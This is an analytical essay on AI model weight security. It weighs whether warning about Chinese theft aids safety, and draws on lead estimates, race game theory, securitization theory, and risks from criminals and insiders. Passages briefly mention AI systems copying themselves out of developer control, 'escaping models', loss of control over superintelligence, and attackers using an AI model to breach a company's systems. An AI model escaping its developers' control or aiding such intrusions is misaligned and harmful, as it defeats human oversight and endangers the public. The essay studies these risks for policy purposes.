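Strong security also slows research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that protection against states would slow safety research "a lot", along with the rest of a company's research. If security slowed the leader by 10% for a year and did not slow China, the leader would lose 1.2 months of its lead. A developer that began 18 months ahead would still gain 5.7 months overall, but one that began four months ahead would gain only about four days.

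The lead may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models?*, another LessWrong post, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would raise Epoch's figure to nearly eight months and the gain from security, before counting its drawbacks, to as much as 2.8 months. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The same article quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who thinks China may have much better models that it hasn't released. American companies also hold back models, so comparing public releases could overstate or understate the lead.

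Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be "years ahead" by default if they could defend their secrets. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, shows that the gap between American and Chinese models on Epoch's index has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025. Poor security could explain the short lead, and Aschenbrenner did name leaked research methods as the most likely way for China to keep up. But published research, distillation and the skill of China's engineers could also explain it. Securing the model weights would not restore a lead lost in any of those ways.

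A better argument for security when the lead is short is that some months matter more than others. The leaders of OpenBrain hesitate to pause when they are two months ahead, though they might have agreed at four. If a company will consider a pause only when its lead is above some minimum, a theft that cuts the lead by three months can remove all the time it would have spent on caution. The average lead in the table doesn't show this. Each month may also matter more once AI systems do most of the research, if they speed up safety work as well as the building of new models.

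### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

The calculation so far treats the whole lead as time for safety work. If a developer spent only a quarter of the lead on safety work, the 6.8-month gain would shrink to 1.7 months and the 1.2-month gain to about nine days.

A longer lead would probably allow more caution. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that testing safeguards uses computing power that could otherwise speed up AI development, so a developer with a close rival has an incentive to test less. They fear that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

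A small example comes from June 2026, when the Trump administration was still debating how to release two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of safety and national security concerns, according to Axios. Sacks made his estimate of a lead of at least six months in the same month. Officials were at least willing to take some time over a release, although that does not mean anyone stopped building the next model. Stamos drew the opposite lesson from the disputes in Washington, saying Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans for "cutting each other off".

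A lead over China is also a national lead, but individual companies usually decide whether to slow down. Even perfect security against Chinese theft would not change the pressure they face from one another. In Epoch AI's figures for spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored within about three points of one another, while the average gap between open and closed models was eight points. If one of those companies had stopped for four months, it would have risked losing customers to the other two long before it lost anything to China.

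Governments could have the same difficulty. In *AI 2027*, the White House learns of the danger from advanced AI and discusses a treaty, but officials prefer to extend the American lead, and Chinese approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement. OpenBrain starts out well ahead of China and uses its lead mainly to automate its research. Theft makes a pause harder, but nothing in the story suggests that OpenBrain would have paused without it.

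Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would let the United States keep a long lead. They argue that rivals would see a country close to dominance through AI as a threat to their survival, whether or not it kept control of the technology, and would sabotage its projects. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They list hostile acts in order of escalation, from spying on developers, through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres and wider conflict, and put the theft of model weights at the same level as covert sabotage.

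Hendrycks and colleagues argue that spying helps keep this standoff stable because each side needs to know what the other is building. A project closed to foreign spies might frighten Beijing more than one that leaked. Aschenbrenner wants security that would give the United States a year or two to be careful, but if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, China could attack before that time was up.

A law could make companies more likely to use a protected lead for safety by requiring every American developer to stop work on a model that failed specified tests. No company would then fall behind a domestic competitor by being careful. Aschenbrenner's list of security measures includes no such requirement, so advocates would have to get one passed separately. The China-theft argument might make that harder, because a lawmaker who voted for security to stay ahead of China has an obvious reason to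 vote against a pause.

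## The case against it from people who want the same safeguards

Some people who fear advanced AI as much as Aschenbrenner does think that arguing from competition with China makes a disaster more likely. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, has held a version of this view for almost a decade. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2017), he and Cave were already trying to describe the rush to powerful AI in terms that would encourage countries to work together. He returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025).

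*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as finding it "plausible" that AI could one day let the leading country consolidate its advantage indefinitely. But he considers it a fiction that the United States and China are already racing for that advantage. Transformer reports that he fears Americans who repeat this story could make it come true.

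In an example from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will build, but they would hold back if they put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at only 5%. Anyone who convinces them that China is racing raises that estimate and may change their decision. Chinese officials who then saw the Americans building would have a reason to start too.

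### Warning of theft and calling for a race

Speeches about China and AI often run together several claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What has to be true | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese intelligence services may steal American model weights | They have the skill and a motive | Better security at AI companies |
| Theft would cost the United States its lead | The lead exists and depends on models that spies can copy | Better security, and other ways of staying ahead |
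| China is racing to build superintelligence | Beijing wants it and is committing money and chips to it | Preparing for a rival, by competing or by negotiating |
| The United States must build superintelligence first | The first builder gains lasting dominance and can control what it has built | Faster development with fewer rules |

A warning about theft requires only the claim in the table's top row, while a call for a race requires the one in the bottom row. Americans for Responsible Innovation went no further than the second row when it advertised its panel on model piracy as a discussion of American leadership. Aschenbrenner made the claim in the bottom row, although he expected China to start racing later. Katzke and Futerman also distinguish wanting to keep a general technological advantage over China, which they call the dominant view in American politics, from racing to superintelligence.

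The critics mostly dispute the bottom row of the table. Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, replied to Aschenbrenner on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. He points out that Aschenbrenner himself calls the control of AI systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem. If nobody can control such systems, no country wins by building them first. Brakel also expects that China and Russia would attack before they let the United States gain a "decisive military advantage". He does not dispute that China could steal American models.

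Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race to superintelligence because they think it could defeat every other army should also fear losing control of it. To give one country a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve so fast that no rival could match it in time. But the faster it improved, the less time researchers would have to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a loss of control is.

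### Is the picture of China misleading?

In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that its leaders have not made it a national target. The government's plans focus on getting businesses to use AI, partly to move the economy away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The country's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI.

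This evidence has limits. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not an independent check on his view. The article also reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through its society, but disputes that China has put less emphasis on AGI as a result. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still judged in October 2026 that China did not "yet appear bent on racing", though Beijing could change its policy.

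Money is also an ambiguous sign of a company's aims. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Zhipu may have spent less because it had more modest aims, or because it had less capital and fewer advanced chips.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument about China's aims weakens the claim that China is racing, but it does little to weaken the claim that China may steal American models. A government that wants AI mainly to modernise its economy can still save money by taking a finished model, and a shortage of chips for training makes theft more attractive.

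China's aims affect how hard its spies would try. SL5 is meant to withstand a top-priority operation, and a government is less likely to order one if it thinks of AI as something like electricity than if it sees AI as a decisive weapon. Advocates can therefore make a good case for SL4 without claiming that China is racing, but they will find it harder to justify SL5 by the Chinese threat alone. American speeches about dominance might also persuade Beijing that the best models are worth a top-priority operation.

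Talk of what "China" is doing can also mislead by grouping together actors with different motives. In a short speech, the word can cover companies accused of distilling American models, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, an engineer who steals an employer's code, and a military intelligence unit. An advocate may believe that Beijing could take over any Chinese company's work whenever it wanted, but that is a further claim that she needs to state and support.

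Advocates can correct this fault fairly easily. They can name the company or agency, say whether it took a model's weights or only its answers, and admit when they are describing what spies could do, rather than what spies have done. They can also say that China does not seem to be racing. These qualifications would probably make the warning less striking in a hearing, which gives advocates a reason to leave them out.

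### Does it help people who want to go faster?

The critics also fear that advocates' warnings about China will help people who oppose any restraint on AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the "spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify the race and lobby against stronger oversight. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a discussion of AI in US-China relations, describes the Trump administration as using the idea of a race to explain its push for more energy production and less regulation of AI companies.

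The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 shows that the same event can support opposite policies. Americans for Responsible Innovation cited it as a reason for more disclosure about security at AI companies. According to Transformer, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order, which Sacks thought had held American companies back.

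Opponents could also use an advocate's own argument against the security rules she wants. If she has told lawmakers that security is meant to protect the American lead, a company can reply that strict rules will slow its research and shrink that lead. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its supporters could easily say that a costly security mandate would do that. The advocate would have a better answer if she had warned mainly about the damage a stolen model could do, because she could then argue that preventing this damage is worth a slower release.

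Safety advocates can still talk about theft, because the possibility of theft is also one of the better reasons not to race. Katzke and Futerman accept RAND's warning that states may be able to steal weights, and they point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. An American project to build superintelligence might end up supplying its rivals. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If those analysts are right, a country that races accepts all the danger of going fast and gets little lasting benefit.

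Theft also changes the earlier example of the American officials, who estimated a 20% chance that China would build a superintelligence if the United States held back. If Chinese developers keep up largely by copying American models, American restraint would leave them less to copy, and the true figure would be lower. A lawmaker who believes that China steals most of its progress therefore has a reason to think that restraint would slow China as well. He may still prefer to tighten security and speed up American development, especially if nobody has pointed out this reason to him.

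Katzke and Futerman raise an objection to security itself. If security keeps Chinese spies out of an American superintelligence project, China can't use them to keep pace and may feel forced to attack the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and his co-authors express much the same fear in their theory of mutual sabotage. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid provoking an attack only if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how close the Americans were, or still thought it had a good chance of winning. They doubt that such a large project could stay secret. China would have a good chance of winning only in a very close race, which would leave no spare time for safety.

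These critics also list costs of extreme security. Isolated networks and constant surveillance could put off talented researchers, and gathering everything in one place would give an enemy a single target. They object more strongly to a secret race, because whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as foreign armies, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. The public would have had no say in who gained control of it.

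These objections apply to the strictest form of weight security even when its supporters never mention China. They are much weaker against less demanding measures, such as limiting which employees can access the weights. A company could adopt those without moving its researchers to a secret site or making Beijing think it could no longer track American progress.

### Could both countries hold back?

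Katzke and Futerman think restraint is possible because they see the contest as a "trust dilemma". In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each would rather hold back if the other does, but neither wants to hold back alone. With these numbers, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will too.

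Warnings about theft could lead lawmakers to doubt that Chinese officials would keep any agreement. Katzke and Futerman answer that each side could check what the other was doing. Inspections can fail because they reveal military secrets along with evidence of compliance, but Katzke and Futerman think this would be less of a problem for superintelligence, because it would require enormous data centres that rivals could observe from a distance. The United States could therefore keep its model weights secret and still let China see whether it was building such a site. They concede that checking would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites.

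Brakel relies on a similar hope. He admits that cooperation would be foolish if China were going to race regardless, and he names Chinese officials and scientists who oppose restraint. But in September 2024 he thought the more cautious side was winning. He cited Xi Jinping's attention to AI risk at a party meeting that July and Xi's letter praising Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist who had warned about reckless AI development.

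The point scores also depend on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is. An official who is sure that the United States could control it might give a lone American victory 20 points instead of 2. He would then want to race whatever China did, so inspections of Chinese data centres would not change his mind. Evidence that the system might escape American control could change it, but warnings about theft don't provide that evidence.

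### Does the fear of China crowd out the fear of AI?

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that talk of a race "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement." One reason to worry is that a witness before Congress has only a few minutes to speak, so talking about spies leaves her less time to discuss loss of control over AI. She could solve this by planning her testimony better.

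A harder problem is that the two warnings suggest different ideas of what a powerful model is. Amadori and colleagues distinguish a "dominance doctrine", in which the first builder of superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone else, from an "extinction doctrine", in which people lose control of it and may not survive. Followers of both largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop but disagree about whether its makers will be able to control it.

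Telling lawmakers that China wants to steal a source of national power fits the dominance doctrine much better. It suggests that whoever holds the weights gains the power, and that Americans are safe as long as Americans keep them. A senator who remembers only this has no reason to worry about what an American company does with its own model. The advocate may get her security rules but leave the senator thinking the problem is solved.

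This complaint applies to the narrow warning about theft as well as to talk of winning, because even an accurate account of Chinese espionage could leave the same impression. The remedy is to mention both dangers to the same audience, as Mark Beall and Jack Clark did before the House select committee on China in 2025. Advocates can also connect the two by explaining that a thief might run a stolen model with fewer precautions, or that some controls that stop spies from copying weights could also stop an AI system from copying itself.

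Staying silent about Chinese theft also has a drawback. Politicians and conservative think tanks already warn about it and will keep doing so whatever safety advocates decide. If the advocates stay out of the debate, lawmakers will hear mostly from people who want to punish the thief, restrict chip exports or build faster. Few of those people have a reason to ask whether a new security rule would also help contain a model that misbehaves.

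Advocates can still appeal to the same lawmakers on grounds of national interest without presenting AI as a contest. Brakel, for example, writes that a race might wipe out humanity, including "all Americans." Katzke and Futerman assume that governments care most about their own survival, and conclude that both countries should hold back. A lawmaker can accept this reasoning without trusting Beijing or putting humanity before his country, but he has to believe that an American superintelligence could escape American control.

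## What securitization theory says about the argument

What a lawmaker will vote for depends partly on whether he fears for the American lead or for people everywhere. In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how such fears take hold. In the process they called securitization, a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival, and an audience then accepts measures it would otherwise refuse.

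Securitization theory holds that no danger is a security issue by nature. *Conceptualizing Security*, an introduction to the theory from E-International Relations, quotes Wæver as calling "securityness" a quality "not of threats but of their handling". *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example. If air pollution from a country's new coal plant kills ten people a year across the border, nobody expects the neighbouring country to bomb the plant. If the same country fires a missile that kills five, bombing the launch site becomes a real possibility, even though fewer people have died.

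### From a speech to a security rule

In the theory, a speaker with some authority declares that a threat will destroy something, called the "referent object", unless people take exceptional measures to save it. The referent object is often a state, but it can also be a civilisation or all of humanity. Buzan and his co-authors compare such a declaration to making a bet or naming a ship, because saying the words is itself an act, as E-International Relations explains in another introduction. But the attempt to securitize an issue succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim.

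Suppose a former Pentagon official tells a congressional committee that Chinese spies will soon steal the weights of America's best model. His career gives him authority, the American lead is the referent object (the thing said to be under threat), and Congress is the audience. He asks for guarded research sites, secrecy and strict vetting of researchers. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, says that people who distrust securitization expect it to bring more executive power, secrecy, suspended rights and state violence. The official's requests include at least secrecy, and granting them would move AI research partly out of ordinary politics.

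Most safety advocates have asked for much less. A security playbook from the National Security Agency is advice, and Ro Khanna's letters to AI companies asked for information. Even a law requiring companies to limit access to their weights would be ordinary regulation if Congress debated it and courts could review it. Only demands like Aschenbrenner's, for data centres guarded like military bases, come close to exceptional measures. The theory's warnings apply much more to his proposals than to a modest security mandate.

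The choice of referent object affects even modest requests, because it determines what else a lawmaker will want.

| Question | If the American lead is under threat | If humanity is under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Which thieves matter? | China above all | Anyone who could cause a catastrophe, including terrorists |
| What if Chinese developers have weak security? | It may be an advantage | It is a danger, because terrorists could steal from them too |
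| What if an American model is dangerous but nobody has stolen it? | Guard it and keep building | Stop using it, and perhaps stop building its successor |
| When is the problem solved? | When China can't catch up by theft | When nobody can misuse the model or lose control of it |

An official who fears for humanity might want to give DeepSeek guidance on guarding its weights, while one who wants to protect the American lead has no reason to help.

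### Sears on why great powers fail to protect humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied why governments so often fail to act on dangers that threaten everyone. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed a security policy centred on the survival of humanity. He developed the idea in his doctoral dissertation, and the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces its abstract.

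Sears wrote about "macrosecuritization", in which the thing to be protected (the "referent object") is larger than a state. He thought that success depended on the great powers, because no world government can act for humanity. The great powers can take extraordinary action together if they agree that a danger threatens everyone. But the attempt fails if each worries first about its own survival, because fear of "the Other" then outweighs fear of the danger itself.

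He examined three cases: efforts to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. According to Deogin, the atomic effort went wrong because the Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb until the United States gave up its own, and because scientists who wanted safeguards lost influence as the subject moved into the national security establishment.

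According to Sears, three things determine whether fear for the nation prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the influence of domestic groups with a stake in the issue, and political leaders' beliefs about the threat. Safety advocates can do little about the balance of power between the United States and China, but they are one of those domestic groups and are trying to change what leaders believe. If Sears is right, even an accurate warning makes joint action on AI less likely if it mentions only Chinese spies.

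His evidence supports this only weakly. A bitter rivalry could cause both the nationalist speeches and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing the speeches would achieve little. Three cases are too few to separate the two explanations. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that Cold War rivals could reach an agreement. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) complain that existing explanations of failure are disparate and ad hoc. They find that no attempt to securitize nuclear weapons or climate change on behalf of humanity has succeeded, but Deogin counts nuclear non-proliferation and warnings of nuclear winter as at least partial successes.

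Deogin applies Sears's ideas to Aschenbrenner, whose *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Three of its seven uses of "existential" describe a race with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. Counting words is crude, since Aschenbrenner discusses controlling AI at length in other terms. But he also names "China, or another adversary" as the thief in the scenario he fears most.

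Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States would protect its lead from theft and use it to proceed carefully. Deogin doubts it, because officials who have come to believe that the nation's survival depends on winning will find it hard to slow down later. Before using the lead for safety, the government would have to undo the fear that had helped it get the lead. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb project had failed, and during the Cold War American officials worried about a "missile gap" that did not exist.

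Yet Deogin supports limiting the spread of model weights and improving cybersecurity, and thinks governments could "easily" do both through "normal politics". This important concession separates weight security from the race Deogin opposes. But the claim that governments could do this easily needs more support. Deogin gives no example of a legislature requiring strong weight security without an appeal to foreign threats, and Arnold recommended such an appeal because he expected resistance to regulation.

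Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that powerful states could pursue their own interests in humanity's name. If American officials said that, for the good of all, only American companies could safely hold the most capable models, Beijing would probably suspect them of doing this. Hobson and Corry also doubt that naming a larger referent object is enough to free security from national ways of thinking, including the division of the world into "us" and "them".

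### Floyd's test for a justified securitization

Some critics think the theory puts too much weight on speech and too little on real threats. A spy's ability to copy a weight file doesn't depend on whether anyone has given a speech about it. The theory can help explain how an advocate persuades Congress, but it offers no way to judge whether she is right. Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, calls the theory analytically strong but "normatively weak". Other things being equal, its founders prefer to return issues to ordinary politics, which Floyd considers impractical when a threat is real.

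In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd also says that an issue is fully securitized only when someone changes their behaviour, not when an audience merely accepts the claim. On that definition, a hearing full of alarm about Chinese theft would be only a "rhetorical" securitization if neither the government nor the companies did anything differently afterwards.

Floyd's *Symposium introduction* adapts principles from the ethics of war to judge when securitization is morally permissible. Her five conditions for starting a securitization are a just reason, a just referent object, the right intention, proportionality and a reasonable chance of success. They apply to measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable because of the harm they risk. An ordinary rule on passwords doesn't need to meet these conditions, but a law that tightly restricted access to AI research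 and excluded many foreign scientists might need to.

**A just reason** requires an objective threat, likely enough to matter, to the survival or essential character of a political order, a group of people or something else of value. Losing customers to a Chinese company would not qualify. Losing a model that could give China a decisive military advantage might, but that depends on disputed forecasts about superintelligence. Rataj, in a thesis on Floyd's theory, explains that Floyd assesses a threat from another actor by examining the actor's intentions and capabilities and comparing its words with its deeds. China's spies are certainly capable, but the evidence that Beijing wants superintelligence is much weaker.

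Floyd's theory requires a just referent object, meaning that the thing being defended must deserve protection. A political order deserves it if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders. Many people would say the United States qualifies. The American lead in AI is worth defending only if it protects such an order or protects people directly, because it is not a political order itself. Humanity qualifies easily, because Floyd considers human beings valuable in themselves.

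**Right intention** requires the speaker to sincerely intend to protect the referent object she names. An advocate who told Congress she wanted to preserve American leadership, but cared only about keeping AI under human control, would fail this requirement even if her measure were excellent and her facts correct. An advocate who sincerely wanted both, as Mark Beall appears to, could meet it.

Floyd's proportionality criterion requires the expected good to exceed the expected harm, and it counts only the good named in the just cause. This is awkward for advocates who value weight security for several benefits. If they justify exceptional measures by the Chinese threat alone, they can't count protection against terrorists and runaway AI as a good, but they must still count lost researchers and a faster race as harms. They could add the other dangers to their stated reasons, but each would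 then have to be likely enough to qualify as a just cause.

**A chance of success.** Exceptional measures must be more likely to work than less harmful alternatives, including ordinary politics. RAND's strictest security level was out of reach in 2024, and Katzke and Futerman write that perfect security is impossible. Access limits and insider-threat programmes would do less harm and might stop many thieves. Advocates of more extreme measures would have to show that these steps are not enough and that their own proposals would work better.

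The China-theft argument is therefore a weak case for emergency powers, mainly because the existential threat is uncertain and milder measures are available. It is a much stronger case for ordinary regulation, which needs good evidence that theft is likely and damaging but doesn't need a threat to national survival. Floyd's standard is also very demanding, and she accepts that no real securitization may ever have met it. In *When is securitization morally required?*, she adds that securitization becomes a duty for governments only as a last resort.

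Once security measures are adopted, Floyd also requires them to respect certain human rights and do as little harm as possible, which would count against excluding researchers simply because they were born in China. The measures must also end once the threat has gone, so strict secrecy around a model should lapse once better models have overtaken it. An advocate who feared terrorists might object, because an outdated model can still help someone make a weapon.

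The criminologist Ian Loader, responding to Floyd in the same symposium, doubts that officials would apply her test. People who securitize an issue often deny that they are doing so, and a sense of emergency leaves little time for moral philosophy. He compares securitization to a moral panic, which observers, but not participants, usually recognise. He is also surprised that Floyd does not require the audience's approval to be legitimate.

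### Treating theft as a risk

In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, the international relations scholar Olaf Corry offers a way to take a danger seriously without naming an enemy. "Riskification" means acting on the conditions that make harm possible. Corry developed the idea for climate change, which involves no hostile army. In Gaan's summary, security against threats deals with direct causes of harm, while the politics of risk aims at long-term precaution.

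A threat approach to protecting model weights focuses on Chinese spies and tries to catch them, punish them or keep them out of laboratories. Under a risk approach, the problem is that too many people can reach the weight file, so the company would reduce that number, inspect its systems regularly and report failures, regardless of who might want the file. RAND's security levels combine the two, since they start from particular attackers but rely mostly on measures that would work against a thief of any nationality.

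The risk approach suits safety advocates because it covers terrorists and disgruntled employees without a separate argument for each, and it gives nobody a reason to race. But it lacks urgency. Companies can argue for years about how much risk is acceptable, whereas a lawmaker who believes that spies are already inside those companies will want to act now.

According to *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), apocalyptic language about the climate rarely led to exceptional measures and mostly helped governments justify ordinary risk management. Warnings about Chinese theft might similarly lead to routine rules about access and audits, which would be a good result for advocates who want those rules. But climate change has no obvious foreign culprit, so alarm about China could easily lead to a more hostile response.

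The language of risk was already common in American AI policy. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) analysed which terms occurred close together in official texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, "risk" had the most connections to other terms, and "safety" was most closely associated with "robustness" and "reliability". The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability". The American texts included Biden's now-revoked executive order, so they are a poor guide to the current administration's views.

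Hobson and Corry warn against mixing the two approaches. Risks are everywhere, so a government that used emergency powers against every risk would always have a reason to use them. In the extreme case, it might watch everyone constantly in case someone built a dangerous technology. Advocates of weight security can avoid this by asking for limits on a small number of very capable models and leaving other AI research alone.

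### Choosing what to securitize

Aschenbrenner called his position "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we must not screw it up". A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to the release of DeepSeek's R1, objected that calling superintelligence a matter of national security treats a political choice as a fact. The writer thought it was probably too late to keep AI out of national security politics altogether, but not too late to influence which parts of AI people come to see as threats.

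The forum writer drew some hope from the history of nuclear weapons. American officials seriously considered using them in Korea in 1953 but not in the Gulf War of 1991, and the political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of that change to a growing taboo. The distinction between strategic and tactical weapons arguably also made nuclear arms easier to govern. The writer wanted similar distinctions for AI, so that alarm would focus on the unrestricted release of dangerous models, very rapid gains in ability, and military uses. The writer complained that Americans had reacted to R1 mainly as a Chinese success and had paid too little attention to the dangers of publishing powerful models for anyone to download.

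Theft could be one of these narrower targets. An advocate could warn about the uncontrolled copying of dangerous models, name Chinese intelligence as one likely thief, and say nothing about who should build superintelligence first. She would still be using the language of national security, but against a practice that many people, including people in China, have reason to fear.

She could not control how others used the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers treat AI leadership as national security, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". It cites the companies' submissions on Trump's AI plan, in which Anthropic asked the administration to strengthen national security frameworks and Amazon wrote that policies that enhance "technological dynamism and open markets" best served American economic and national security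 interests. A lawmaker who sees AI as a matter of national survival may find Amazon's request at least as persuasive as a call to secure model weights.

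## Reasons to secure model weights that do not involve China

Advocates can ask Congress for model weight security without mentioning China. Criminals might steal a model, an employee might leak or secretly alter it, and an AI system might copy itself out of its developer's control. These dangers would exist whichever country led in AI. Like the Chinese threat, though, they are mostly hypothetical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of AI, found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025, although RAND had counted one or two leaks.

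### Criminals and terrorists

If someone stole a model's weights and ran a private copy, the developer could not detect misuse and act on it, as it can with accounts on its own service. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic revealed that someone had used its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company banned and reported accounts that misused its AI and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

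MIRI considers a model's safeguards cheap to remove, but a thief might not even have to remove them. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that researchers often evaluate "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the guardrails of the public version. A thief could steal one of those instead.

Criminals can already download powerful models for free, which limits how much securing a closed model can hinder them. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026 and says that it outperforms some leading closed models in certain categories, CBS News reports. Criminals would gain from stealing an American model only if it can do things that free models can't. If free models are four to seven months behind in hacking, as AISI estimated, then keeping one model's weights away from criminals delays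 them by about that long. The delay could matter a great deal if software companies use it to fix the flaws that the model can find.

Criminals are also less likely to succeed than spies. RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. Organised crime falls between the two.

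AI may be narrowing that gap. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on RAND's study, expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly dangerous. In July 2026, three researchers at a small security firm, Hacktron AI, used an Anthropic model to get into some of OpenAI's internal systems and reached a large store of the company's code, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI says it keeps its model weights elsewhere.

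### Tests and release limits

Many proposals for making AI safer rely on someone deciding whether a model is fit to use. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, for example, proposes that regulators test every capable model, American or Chinese, for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and to escape human control. A model that failed could not be sold in the United States, and regulators could withdraw an approved model if later tests revealed a flaw.

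These powers work on companies that want customers, but a thief doesn't need permission to sell anything. A thief who steals a model during development may be using it before testing is finished. Suppose a developer discovers six months after release that its model can help design a dangerous virus. The developer can add filters, retrain the model or take it offline, but the stolen copy will keep the ability.

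Securing model weights protects other safety rules as well as the model, so a lawmaker who supports testing has a reason to support weight security even if they have no opinion about China.

Securing model weights can't enforce a release limit by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its hacking model Mythos Preview to selected organisations. According to the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group of users reportedly reached the model on the day the limited release began. They did not need to steal the weights. But because the model was still running under Anthropic's control, the company could in principle shut them out again.

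### Insiders

Employees and contractors may already have the access that an outside thief would spend months trying to get. Transformer describes how a malicious insider could hand a powerful internal model's weights to a foreign government, or remove the model's safety filters and use it for a large cyberattack. The insider might act for money, out of conviction or under blackmail, and could sell the weights to anyone.

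A recent prosecution shows why a rule aimed only at China would be too narrow. In October 2026 federal agents arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that he is charged with illegal recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. The case has not been decided, and it concerns conversations rather than model weights.

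Some insiders have no foreign connection. Mint reports that OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that employees took confidential files when they changed jobs.

The two main defences against insider theft are to give fewer people access to the weights and to require two people to approve any sensitive action. To illustrate with an invented rate, suppose each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one of them tries is about 63%. If only 50 people have access, it falls to about 5%. If a theft also requires two people to act together, the chance that the 50 include at least two thieves is about 0.1%, and those thieves would still have to find each other.

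The calculation underestimates the risk from intelligence services, which can deliberately recruit two people. It is more realistic for someone with a grudge. Neither measure requires knowing where an employee was born.

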